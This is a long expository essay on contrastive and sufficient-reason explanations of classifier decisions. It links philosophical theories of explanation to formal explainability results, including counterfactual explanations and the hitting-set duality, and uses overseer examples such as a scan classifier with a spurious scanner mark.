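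Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, gives a different argument for contrastivism, which compares explaining with making excuses. Suppose John leaves the dishes dirty, his roommate reproaches him, and John replies that it was a busy week. In Khalifa's view, demands for explanation in science are also reproaches. Copernicus held that the Earth moves, so his critics expected nearer stars to appear to shift against more distant ones over the year, but nobody could see any shift. The critics were in effect telling Copernicus that he had no right to believe both that the Earth moves and that there was no visible shift. He explained the observation by saying that the stars were much farther away than people thought. The foil, a visible shift, was what someone could reasonably have expected given a view that was open to dispute at the time.

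Khalifa's account fits an overseer who already suspects something. She might tell the bank that two applicants had the same income and debts, so it had no right to treat them differently. The account also explains why some foils are silly, because nobody had any reason to expect Sutton to paint banks pink. But it makes foils depend on expectations, and a spurious rule can produce the decisions that everyone expects. Modelling explanations on excuses is also risky, since a good excuse may satisfy an audience without being the whole truth. Khalifa partly guards against this by requiring successful explanations to follow the standards of a well-functioning community of inquirers.

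Opponents of contrastivism try to reduce contrastive questions to ordinary ones. In Temple's version, "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?" Lipton's paresis case is awkward for the idea that P must exclude Q, but a reduction to the bare conjunction can handle it by explaining why Smith is ill and why Jones isn't. The reduction has more trouble when P and Q exclude each other, because, as Sober points out, "P and not Q" is then logically equivalent to P, whichever incompatible foil we choose. Yet the answer to a contrastive question can depend on the foil. Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the candy store because it had more money, and the bank rather than the bar because bar owners keep weapons and will use them.

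Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. In an example that Gijsbers discusses, Lipton went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* because he prefers contemporary plays. This preference doesn't explain why he went out at all. John Carroll, who defends the conjunctive view, replied that it does explain why he went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the example of a man who hates contemporary plays but hates old ones even more. He also prefers contemporary plays to old ones, but it would be bizarre to say that this explains why he went to the theatre. When the question mentions *Candide*, the person answering may take it for granted that Lipton was going to see one of the two plays.

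I find this reply convincing, and it should worry an overseer. Suppose a bank's system can accept an application, refuse it or send it to a member of staff. If the overseer asks why the system refused an application rather than sending it to staff, a true answer only has to explain the choice between those two outcomes. It need not mention the applicant's address, even if the address ruled out acceptance.

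Contrastivism has its own problems. A contrastivist can always turn "why P?" into "why P rather than not-P?", and Gijsbers did so in 2011 to get a unified theory. By 2018, Shan reports, he considered the move ad hoc. Michael Strevens argues that the two questions are not equivalent, because the second also requires an explanation of why not-P did not occur. Contrastivists can reply that the foil should be more specific than not-P. But Paul Markwick, following Paul Humphreys, argues that a person may want to know why the copper burned green without wondering about any other colour.

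In his 2018 paper, Gijsbers tried to reconcile the two sides. He argued that they disagree only about what should be called an "explanation", the full explanation of a fact, which covers every possible contrast, or a contrastive explanation, which is part of it. Shan doubts that this settles the matter, because if only an answer to every possible contrast is non-contrastive, nobody has ever given a non-contrastive explanation, and it is unclear what use the distinction is. Shan thinks the debate can continue as a practical one about which kind of analysis is more fruitful.

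A full explanation is easier to give for a classifier than for a car crash, whose causal history runs back indefinitely. The scan classifier has only eight possible inputs, and the complete reason S ∨ (A ∧ B) gives every ground for its decision on the scan with all three features. It doesn't explain how the classifier came to have this rule, which would require the history of its training. Because there are only two labels, "why urgent?" and "why urgent rather than routine?" have the same foil, so it hardly matters to an overseer whether all why-questions are implicitly contrastive. It matters more whether the answer lists features that were enough for the label or features that would have to change for the label to be different.

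### The case for sufficient conditions

Some philosophers have thought that explaining an event means showing that it had to happen. Carl Hempel gave this idea its classic form in the covering-law model, also called the deductive-nomological model. In this model, an explanation is a valid argument whose premises include a law of nature and some particular facts, and whose conclusion is that the event occurred. For example, a metal bar expanded because someone heated it and all metals expand when heated. A sufficient reason is similar, with the classifier's rule in place of the law. The features in the reason are the particular facts, and the decision is the conclusion.

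Henry Kyburg found a famous counterexample to Hempel's requirements for explanations. A magician casts a spell on some table salt and puts it in water, and it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the argument "this is hexed salt, it is in water, therefore it dissolves" meets the requirements, although the spell didn't make the salt dissolve. The minimality condition on sufficient reasons excludes the spell, because being salt in water is enough to guarantee that it dissolves.

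Hempel could not have solved the problem just by banning superfluous premises. If the only law in the argument is about hexed salt, the argument needs the premise that the salt is hexed. The deletion test works on a classifier because it covers the whole rule, including how the rule classifies unhexed salt. Constraints can undo this. If the magician hexes all the salt in a laboratory and nothing else, a constrained reason may include the fact that a sample is hexed instead of the fact that it is salt.

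Hempel also extended the model to laws that make an event only probable. According to Sober, Hempel held that a hypothesis explains an event only if it gives the event a probability above 0.5. Probabilistic sufficient reasons have a similar threshold, δ, and the best objection to Hempel, that improbable events can also be explained, applies to them too. If both parents carry one copy of gene variant A and one of B, their child has only a 0.25 probability of inheriting A from both. When the child does, the parents' genes and the process of inheritance still explain it. A high δ makes a reason a more reliable guide to other cases, but not a better account of what produced the event being explained.

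John Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) is even closer to the modern definition. Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit was not enough alone, because there also had to be flammable material nearby. The material would not have caught fire without the short circuit, which was enough together with the other conditions. But the fire could have started in another way, for instance if an arsonist had used petrol. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition.

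The opacity in the sufficient reason {A, B} fits this description. It is not sufficient alone, but the set needs it, and the set is sufficient but not necessary, because the scanner's mark would also have been enough. In general, a feature in a sufficient reason is an INUS condition of the decision if the reason has at least two members and the classifier could have reached the same decision without that reason. The mark is sufficient alone, so it doesn't meet the "insufficient" requirement in INUS. Mackie covers such cases by calling these factors "at least" INUS conditions.

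The two ideas give different answers when a case has more than one sufficient set. Mackie counts an INUS condition as a cause of a particular event only if no rival sufficient set was present. A scan with the mark, the opacity and the fever contains two such sets, so by his test none of the three features caused the label. Asking whether the event would have happened anyway gives the same result for the mark, since the scan would still have been labelled urgent without it. Sufficient reasons still include the mark. That may make them a poor theory of causation, but an overseer should want the mark included, because it would also be enough for the scan of a patient with no symptoms to be labelled urgent.

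In *Depth* (2008), Strevens uses sufficiency to define what makes a difference to an event. He starts with a true description of a causal process that entails the event, removes everything the entailment doesn't require, and makes the rest as general as possible. If a stone broke a window, for example, the stone's exact weight of 212 grams is replaced by the fact that it was heavy enough. The removal resembles the deletion procedure for sufficient reasons, and the generalization resembles the widening of exact values into ranges. Strevens also requires cohesion, which prevents an explanation from joining unrelated processes with "or". By that standard, the complete reason S ∨ (A ∧ B) would be two explanations, though an overseer may want to see both.

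Lipton concedes that sufficiency is attractive, because we often want to know that something had to happen as it did, but he has a practical objection. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and God supplies a full covering-law explanation. Many of the causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's running at all, so a driver who removed one of those would only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more useful for repairs. Even a correct sufficient explanation doesn't show which of its premises would have been false if the event had not occurred.

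Sober, on the other hand, holds that a true deterministic theory explains every contrast among the outcomes it covers, because it gives the actual outcome probability one and every alternative probability zero. A sufficient reason made up of features that really drive the decision would therefore explain why the scan is urgent rather than routine, or rather than any other label the hospital might add to the same rule's possible outputs. I don't think he and Lipton contradict each other. A sufficient reason rules out every foil, but someone who wants to know what to change needs to know where the fact and one particular foil diverge.

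Lipton's driver also has an advantage over many overseers, because he can see the smoke that signals a fault. The scan classifier labels nearly all intensive-care patients correctly, so its overseer sees no reason to ask why the system is faulty rather than normal.

### Miller's argument for contrastive explanations in AI

Miller made the contrast theory influential in computer science. He argues, roughly, that AI systems should explain their decisions contrastively because people who ask for explanations are asking contrastive questions, and a good explanation answers the question asked.

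The first premise is well supported in everyday life. Miller reports that in user studies by Lim and Dey, "why not?" was a common question about software that adapts to its surroundings. He also cites psychological evidence that people ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, in which case the expected event can serve as the foil. But he also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people ask plain questions, with no foil, when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world. Miller also focuses on everyday explanations of particular events and sets aside explanations of general relationships. An overseer, however, asks about particular decisions because she wants to know the general rule.

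The second premise is reasonable as a rule of conversation. In one of Miller's examples, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either. Even a true answer is useless if it addresses the wrong foil. But an overseer can also get a good answer to a bad question, as the compliance officer does when the explanation from the bank's software includes the applicant's income but not the address.

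Miller's survey also shows that the causes people select are not always the ones an overseer needs. People favour abnormal causes, so when asked why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, they mention the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the air, which is present at every launch. On an intensive-care ward where every scan carries the scanner's mark, an explanation that favoured abnormal causes would leave out the mark for the same reason. People also tend to prefer necessary causes. Miller describes beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. The temperature seems a better explanation than the mutation, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. If a spurious cue played the role of one of the mutations, an explanation that followed people's preferences would leave it out.

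The step to the conclusion relies on a further claim, that complete explanations are too demanding for people to take in. Miller illustrates it with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods from this table:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

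A program can explain why an image shows a beetle rather than a spider by citing the animal's six legs. A fly also has six legs, so the program must mention the eyes to explain why the image shows a beetle rather than a fly. Without a foil, Miller says, the program would have to cite all the causes to explain why the image shows a beetle.

A sufficient reason doesn't have to list every cause. If the animals in these four rows are the only possible ones, "two eyes" is enough to establish that the animal is a beetle and not a spider, bee or fly. For a fly, two features are enough, such as five eyes and two wings. The argument against listing every cause therefore doesn't apply to minimal sufficient reasons. They can also be long, depending on the classifier, but contrastive explanations are not always shorter.

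Miller's conclusion holds for someone who has a definite question. He points out that a person who names a foil also shows which part of the model they don't understand, and a system that ignored this would waste their time. But it doesn't follow that contrastive explanations are best for someone looking for faults. Whether they help people find more faults needs to be tested in experiments.

### When the foil is missing or misunderstood

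People often leave the foil out of their questions, so a system has to work out which one they mean. Miller suggests that it might ask, or infer the foil from what is abnormal about the case, or even from gestures and eye movements. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, warn that the foil a reader has in mind may not be the one the explanation addresses. Suppose a system recommends hiring someone and gives her work experience as the reason. If the alternative was to hire nobody, the explanation might also have mentioned her degree, but the degree would be irrelevant if the alternative was a rival with the same one. A reader who wrongly assumes that the alternative was to hire nobody may conclude that the system ignores degrees.

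To avoid this, Jacovi and colleagues make the foil explicit. The last layer of a typical neural classifier represents the input as a vector **h** and gives each class y a score **w**ᵧ · **h**, where **w**ᵧ is that class's weight vector. The model scores the fact y\* higher than the foil y′ exactly when (**w**ᵧ\* − **w**ᵧ′) · **h** is positive. So only the part of **h** along the direction **w**ᵧ\* − **w**ᵧ′ matters for this contrast, and their method discards the rest. They can then remove a suspected cue from the input or from **h** and measure how much the fact's advantage over the foil shrinks.

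One of their results depended heavily on the foil. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither ("neutral"). Such models are known to rely on a spurious cue. They tend to answer "follows" when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed traces of this cue and measured the probability of "follows" as a share of the combined probability of "follows" and the foil. The share fell by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" but by only 0.006 when it was "contradicts". An overseer who asked why the model answered "follows" rather than "contradicts" would have seen almost no sign of the cue.

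This is a serious objection to relying on contrasts for oversight. An overseer looking for an unknown bad rule doesn't know which foil will expose it. Humphreys, in *Scientific Explanation*, describes physicians in a similar position. In 1981, doctors in Los Angeles and New York noticed a cluster of formerly rare illnesses, mainly in young men, and simply asked what the explanation was. They had no particular cause in mind, so they had no obvious way to choose a comparison that would reveal the actual cause.

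When there are only a few classes, the overseer can try each one as the foil, which would have exposed the cue in the sentence example. The formal definition of a contrastive explanation doesn't require choosing a foil, because it accepts a change to any other class. Jacovi and colleagues can also start from a cue and rank the foils by how much the cue matters against each. That helps an overseer who suspects a cue but doesn't know what to ask about it. These approaches are of little use for the scan classifier, which has two labels and a fault that nobody suspects.

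I think the best reply comes from Lipton's point that choosing a similar case as the foil holds fixed everything the two cases share, including what we don't know about. So the overseer needs to know only which features are good grounds for a label, not which are bad. She can look for two patients with the same opacity and fever whose scans got different labels. Such a pair would prove that something else affects the label, because a classifier that used only those two features would label both scans the same way. She can then look for the cause among the remaining differences between the scans.

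But the hospital's records may contain no such pair, for instance if every marked scan came from a patient with both an opacity and a fever. Erasing the mark from one of those scans wouldn't help, because the opacity and fever would still make it urgent. She would do better to start with a healthy patient's routine scan and have the software search for the smallest change that makes it urgent. The search would return the scanner's mark, although she had never thought to ask about it.

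## Contrastive explanations of a classifier's decision

Before software can search for the smallest change that makes a healthy patient's scan urgent, it needs a precise definition of a change that alters the decision. Let v be the instance to explain, and let Y be a set of features. Hold every feature outside Y at its value in v, and let the features in Y take any values at all. Changing Y can alter the decision if at least one of the resulting instances gets a different class:

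there is an x in D₁ × … × Dₙ such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a minimal set of this kind, so changing only some of its features never changes the class. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) introduced the definition, and *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) stated it with an explicit "there is", as here. A sufficient reason must hold for every completion, whereas a contrastive explanation needs only one altered instance with a different class, which computer scientists call a witness.

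The scan with the scanner's mark (S), the opacity (A) and the fever (B) is urgent according to the classifier S ∨ (A ∧ B). No single change makes it routine. Without the mark, the opacity and the fever together still make it urgent, and with the mark, it stays urgent even if one or both of them are removed. Removing the mark and the opacity makes the scan routine, and so does removing the mark and the fever, because neither symptom is enough on its own. The decision therefore has exactly two contrastive explanations, {S, A} and {S, B}. Both include the mark, but {A, B}, one of the decision's two sufficient reasons, does not.

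Software can find a contrastive explanation with a procedure that mirrors the deletion procedure for sufficient reasons. It starts with every feature free to change, then fixes each in turn at its actual value. If the solver can still reach a different class, the software keeps that feature fixed; otherwise, it frees the feature again and adds it to the explanation.

The order in which the procedure tries the features matters here as well. The healthy patient's routine scan, with no mark, opacity or fever, has two contrastive explanations, {S} and {A, B}. If the procedure tries the mark first, the opacity and the fever could still make the scan urgent without it, so the procedure holds the mark fixed and returns {A, B}. The other four of the six possible orders return {S}. An overseer who wants to be sure of seeing the mark needs software that looks for the smallest explanation, or for all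 of them.

### Any other class, or one in particular

The definition allows a change to any other class. Ignatiev and colleagues call this the basic form. They distinguish it from a targeted form, which replaces f(x) ≠ f(v) with f(x) = q to answer "why not class q?" The two forms are the same when there are only two classes.

With three classes, basic and targeted contrastive explanations can differ in a way that matters to an overseer. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who earns less than €30,000. It accepts other applicants who live in the south and sends those who live in the north to a member of staff. For a low earner in the north, the only basic contrastive explanation of the refusal is {income}, because a higher income would have sent the application to staff. The only explanation targeted at acceptance is {income, address}. The sufficient reason for the refusal, a low income, also omits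 the address. The overseer has to ask about acceptance in particular to learn from this case that the bank treats northerners differently.

However, only the basic form has the mathematical advantage of duality, which means that the set of all sufficient reasons determines the set of all contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

### Three things called counterfactual

Writers on AI use the word "counterfactual" for a set of features, for a single altered instance, and for a conditional sentence. The refused loan from the beginning, where the bank turns down anyone who both earns less than €30,000 and lives in the north, shows how they differ:

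| Kind | Example | What makes it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | {income} | Some other income would have changed the decision |
| Altered instance | The same application with an income of €30,000 | The bank accepts this application |
| Closest-world conditional | "If the applicant had earned €30,000 or more, the bank would have lent the money" | The bank accepts all the closest applications with such an income |

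Many altered instances can correspond to the same set of features. In an example by Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, every feature can be 0, 1 or 2 and starts at 1, and the decision changes whenever features 1 and 3 both change. The contrastive explanation {1, 3} then has four of these altered instances, or witnesses, because each of the two features can change to 0 or 2.

The best-known proposal for explaining decisions with altered instances is by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their model sentence tells a loan applicant that the bank refused because her income was £30,000 and would have made an offer had it been £45,000. To find such an instance x′ for a classifier that outputs a score, they minimise

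λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original instance, y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance between the two instances. The software raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to y′. For d, they recommend adding up the changes to all the features after dividing each change by the feature's typical spread in the data. This tends to produce instances in which only a few features change.

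The conditional comes from philosophy. On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when, among the possible worlds where A is true, C is true in all those closest to ours (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019). Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world, but Lewis denied it (*Supplement to Counterfactuals*). The scan with all three features has two closest routine scans, each differing from it in only two features. Both lack the scanner's mark, so either philosopher could accept "if this scan had been routine, it would not have had the mark".

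*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) applies this account to classifiers with only yes-or-no features. It measures the distance between two instances by counting the features on which the instances differ. In its example, a bank lends to people who have a job and who are either male or own property. The bank refuses Alice, who has a job but rents her flat. Her gender and her lack of property are each a contrastive explanation. Liu and Lorini note that buying property would be the easier change for her to make, but that she could also complain that the bank is biased.

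They prove that every contrastive explanation gives a true conditional: if all the features in it had been reversed, the decision would have been different. But not every true conditional of this form gives a contrastive explanation. The urgent scan would have been routine without the mark, the opacity and the fever, yet {S, A, B} is not a contrastive explanation, because two of those changes would have been enough.

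The proof depends on each feature having only two possible values. If income can be any amount, {income} is a contrastive explanation of the refused loan, yet "if her income had been different, the bank would have lent the money" is false. Changing her income to €25,000 or to €60,000 changes the same single feature, but the bank would still refuse the loan at €25,000. This explanation means only that some change in income would get her the loan.

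### What one altered instance shows

An altered instance shows the model's decision for only one possible input. Even if the bank would have lent to an applicant had she earned £45,000, it might have refused her at £50,000, because a complicated model can reverse its decision again. It might also refuse other applicants who earn £45,000.

Wachter and colleagues give an example in which this matters for discrimination. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Models trained on these data are biased against black students. For each of five students, the researchers then searched for the closest altered record that would give an average predicted grade. Only the exam score changed for the three white students, while both the exam score and race changed for the two black students.

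An overseer who read only the white students' explanations would have seen no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues therefore treated an explanation that changes a person's race as evidence that the prediction depended on race, but didn't take the absence of such a change as evidence that race played no part. They also thought that large-scale statistical analysis would probably uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

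### Altered inputs that could not occur

In the same experiment, the search also returned some impossible values. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first search returned races such as 0.3 and −1. When Wachter and colleagues forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. Their first distance measure had treated a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in exam score, although exam scores vary far more. Dividing each change by the feature's spread removed these impossible values.

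Contrastive explanations are harder to produce for images, because changes too small for people to see can make a neural network assign a picture to a different class. Methods for finding such changes are closely related to methods for finding the altered instances used in contrastive explanations. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these altered pictures lie just outside the space of real images, and conclude that it is at least as important for an altered input to be possible as to be close to the original. Their own method treats features as independent, so it can raise someone's income without changing her job.

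One remedy is to require x to be a possible instance, as Liu and Lorini's framework allows. But such constraints can hide a fault, as they can with sufficient reasons. Suppose again that every marked scan in the hospital's records came from a patient with both an opacity and a fever, and that the software treats this as a constraint. The healthy patient's routine scan then has only one contrastive explanation, {A, B}. {S} is no longer one, because its witness is a marked scan of a healthy patient, which the constraint rules out.

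The overseer needs to see that witness. Healthy patients will have marked scans as soon as the hospital sends its outpatients through the intensive-care scanner, whereas no student can have a race of 0.3. Altered instances that resemble ordinary cases are best for someone looking for advice, but an overseer also needs instances that could occur and haven't yet.

### Changed features, witness and support

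Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed a form that adds a guarantee to a contrastive explanation. They call it a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, and it has three parts:

- a minimal set Y of features to change
- a witness w, an instance that differs from v only on Y and gets a new class q
- a support Z, a set of unchanged features that must keep their values

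The guarantee is that nothing else matters:

for every x in D₁ × … × Dₙ, if xᵢ = wᵢ for all i in Y and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in Z, then f(x) = q.

Their worked example has three yes-or-no features and the rule (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃. This is the scan classifier with different letters, where x₁ is the opacity, x₂ the fever and x₃ the scanner's mark. They explain the instance (1, 0, 0), which is a routine scan with only an opacity. Changing x₂ to 1 gives the witness (1, 1, 0). Its support is {x₁}, because a scan with a fever is certain to be urgent as long as the opacity remains, whatever x₃ is. Changing x₃ to 1 gives the witness (1, 0, 1). Its support is empty, from which an overseer can tell that the mark is enough to make the scan urgent, with or without an opacity or a fever.

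The changed features Y and the support Z together always contain a sufficient reason for the new decision. The witness w has the same values as v outside Y, including on Z. Fixing Y and Z at w's values therefore guarantees class q, so together they form a sufficient set for the decision on w. Removing any superfluous features leaves a sufficient reason. In the example, no features are superfluous, and the sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂} for (1, 1, 0) and {x₃} for (1, 0, 1).

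To compute a support, the software finds a contrastive explanation Y and its witness, fixes every feature at the witness's value, and applies the deletion procedure to the features outside Y. For (1, 1, 0), freeing x₁ would allow a routine scan with only a fever, so x₁ stays fixed. Freeing x₃ does not affect the class, so x₃ drops out. The features in Y need no test because Y is minimal. If one of them were superfluous, the software could return it to its original value and still have class q, so changing the rest of Y would have been enough to change the decision.

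Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sets of changed features in these explanations are exactly the contrastive explanations. The new part is the support, which shows how far the witness generalises. If the support has to include every unchanged feature, the guarantee covers only the witness. The support can also depend on the order in which the software tests the features.

### Short changes and long supports

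In a 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues found that contrastive explanations tended to be more numerous than sufficient reasons but smaller, often with a single feature. They suggested that users might prefer contrastive explanations because smaller explanations are easier to interpret. The 2026 experiment measures how much a contrastive explanation assumes.

It used 21 public datasets, each a table with between 7 and 60 features, and explained 3,755 predictions. For each dataset, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva trained an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The software explained every prediction by both kinds of model within the five-minute limit, with these results:

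| | Tree ensembles: mean | Median | Neural networks: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in a sufficient reason | 9.0 | 8 | 19.7 | 15 |
| Features changed | 2.0 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Features in the support | 8.2 | 7 | 20.6 | 17 |
| Seconds for a sufficient reason | 1.53 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Seconds for a contrastive explanation | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Seconds for a conjunctive counterfactual | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

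A full closest-world explanation took much longer to compute. It has to list every altered instance that changes the decision with the fewest possible changes. The experiment included these explanations only for the tree ensembles, which divide each feature's range into finitely many intervals. The software ran out of time on 428 of the 3,755 predictions. For the rest, it found between 1 and 17,697 closest instances, with a median of 19. The mean time was 52 seconds, counting each unfinished run as 300 seconds.

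The guarantees were also much broader for trees than for networks. On average, 58% of the features were free to take any value in the tree ensembles, compared with 17% in the networks. In 22% of the network cases, the guarantee covered only the witness. Choosing a witness further from the boundary between classes reduced this to 12%. Some of the free features in the tree ensembles were ones that the model never used. On one dataset, the ensemble classified every test case correctly using only one of 58 features, which an overseer would have good reason to investigate.

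Ignatiev and colleagues also tested three programs that each return one altered instance. Of these, DiCE changed the fewest features on average. Their own method changed no more features than DiCE in 87% of cases for tree ensembles and 80% for networks. An implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method changed about 20 features on average, partly because it minimises the total size of the changes and not their number.

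Many of those changes were unnecessary. For 99% of this implementation's instances on the tree ensembles, and 83% on the networks, the software found a sufficient reason for the new decision that left out at least one changed feature, so the decision would still have changed if that feature had kept its original value. A changed race in such an instance therefore doesn't show that the decision depended on race unless the software has found the closest instance, or someone changes the race back and checks the decision.

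For an overseer, the most important figures in the table are the networks' medians of one changed feature and 17 features in the support. "The decision would have been different if this feature had changed" is short and true, but it guarantees the outcome only for a person who is the same in every other respect. Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's example of a match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there is oxygen, the match is dry, there is little wind, and other conditions with no obvious end to the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the sentence can become false if one adds that the room has no oxygen. The support is a finite list of such conditions, and software can compute it.

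Sometimes a bad rule shows up only in that list. Suppose a scan has an opacity and a fever but no scanner's mark, and the classifier correctly classifies it as urgent. The only sufficient reason is {A, B}, and the contrastive explanations are {A} and {B}. A sound classifier that followed the rule "A and B" would have the same sufficient reason and contrastive explanations. The two classifiers differ in the support when the fever is the changed feature. For the sound classifier, the support is empty, because no scan without a fever is urgent. For the faulty one, it is {S}, because without the fever the scan is routine only as long as the mark stays absent. In a network like those in the experiment, the mark could be one of 17 features in the support, and the overseer would have to pick it out. If the software displayed only the changed feature, she would not see the mark at all.

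## How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

Anyone who has the full list of sufficient reasons for a decision can work out all its contrastive explanations without running the classifier again. The full list of contrastive explanations gives all the sufficient reasons in the same way. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this in 2020. Their theorem uses the idea of a hitting set, which is a set that shares at least one element with every set in a given collection. A hitting set is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of those sets. The theorem has two halves:

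- The sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations.
- The contrastive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons.

The urgent scan with the scanner's mark (S), the opacity (A) and the fever (B) has the sufficient reasons {S} and {A, B}. A set that hits both must contain S and at least one of A and B, so the minimal hitting sets are {S, A} and {S, B}, which are the scan's two contrastive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits both of these must contain either S or both A and B, so the minimal hitting sets are the sufficient reasons {S} and {A, B}.

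The calculation is like multiplying out brackets in algebra. The complete reason for the decision, S ∨ (A ∧ B), is equivalent to (S ∨ A) ∧ (S ∨ B). The sufficient reasons are the parts joined by "or" in the first formula, and the contrastive explanations are the bracketed parts of the second.

### Why the theorem holds

Let F be the set of all features and v the instance. Say that a set of features can change the decision if some change to those features alone gives a different class, whether or not the set is minimal. The proof needs two facts:

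1. A set Y can change the decision exactly when F \ Y, the set of all the other features, is not sufficient. Both conditions mean that some instance agrees with v outside Y and gets a different class.
2. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because it only rules out completions.

Every sufficient set X shares at least one element with every contrastive explanation Y. Suppose they shared none. Then F \ Y would contain all of X, so it would be sufficient by fact 2. By fact 1, Y could not change the decision, so it would not be a contrastive explanation.

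Now suppose that X is not sufficient. By fact 1, F \ X can change the decision. We can remove features from F \ X one at a time until no more can be removed without losing this ability. The remaining features form a contrastive explanation that has no feature in common with X.

The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal such sets are the sufficient reasons. The second half of the theorem has a similar proof. If Y misses a sufficient reason, then F \ Y contains that reason and is sufficient, so Y cannot change the decision. Conversely, if Y cannot change the decision, then F \ Y is sufficient and contains a sufficient reason, which Y misses.

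The proof holds for any type of model, any number of classes and any number of feature values. It also holds if both definitions ignore the same impossible instances. So if a constraint removes a cue from every explanation of one kind, it also removes it from every explanation of the other. For example, if marked scans are assumed always to come with an opacity and a fever, the only contrastive explanation for the healthy patient's routine scan is {A, B}. Its sufficient reasons are then {A} and {B}, so the mark appears in neither kind of explanation.

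Ignatiev and colleagues instead derived the theorem from a result in Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), which is about faulty devices. When a circuit gives a wrong output, some groups of components cannot all be working properly. Reiter called these groups conflict sets. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the output. It must include at least one component from every conflict set, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

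The theorem applies to classifiers because a classifier's decision can be written as a list of statements that contradict one another. Take the three statements that the mark, the opacity and the fever are present, and add the false claim that the classifier calls this scan routine. A minimal group of the three statements that contradicts the false claim is a minimal unsatisfiable subset. The two such subsets, {S} and {A, B}, are the sufficient reasons. A minimal group whose withdrawal removes the contradiction is a minimal correction subset. The two such subsets, {S, A} and {S, B}, are the contrastive explanations. Computer scientists already had fast programs for finding both kinds of subset, which Ignatiev and colleagues could adapt. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) gives a direct proof and extends the theorem to instances with missing values, such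 as a loan application with blanks.

### What follows for single features

A feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation, as Marques-Silva notes in his survey. If a feature belonged to a sufficient reason but to no contrastive explanation, the reason would still hit every contrastive explanation with that feature removed, so it would not be a minimal hitting set. The same argument works in the other direction. An overseer who has a complete list of either kind of explanation therefore knows every feature that appears in the other kind.

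Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, so if an explanation of either kind has only one feature, that feature belongs to every explanation of the other kind. {S} is a sufficient reason for the urgent scan, so both of that scan's contrastive explanations contain S. Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 example, the routine scan with only an opacity, has the contrastive explanations {B} and {S}, so its only sufficient reason must contain both features. A feature is necessary in Darwiche and Hirth's sense if it appears in every sufficient reason, so the necessary features are exactly the one-feature contrastive explanations.

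The theorem also gives a way to check explanation software, because every sufficient reason for a decision shares a feature with every contrastive explanation of it. If a tool reports "low income" as a sufficient reason for refusing a loan and "address" as a contrastive explanation of the same refusal, at least one is wrong.

But a complete list of one kind gives as much information as both lists together. If two rules have the same sufficient reasons for a case, they must also have the same contrastive explanations. This is why the faulty rule and the sound rule "A and B" gave matching explanations of both kinds for the urgent scan with an opacity, a fever and no mark.

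### Listing all the explanations

One list can be far longer than the other. Suppose a bank has twenty requirements and accepts either of two documents as proof of each. An applicant hands in all forty documents and gets the loan. There are twenty contrastive explanations, each consisting of the two documents for one requirement. A sufficient reason takes one document from each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. If the bank had instead approved anyone who supplied both documents for at least one requirement, the two numbers would be swapped. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) point out in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* that this kind of explosion occurs whenever the explanations of one kind have no features in common.

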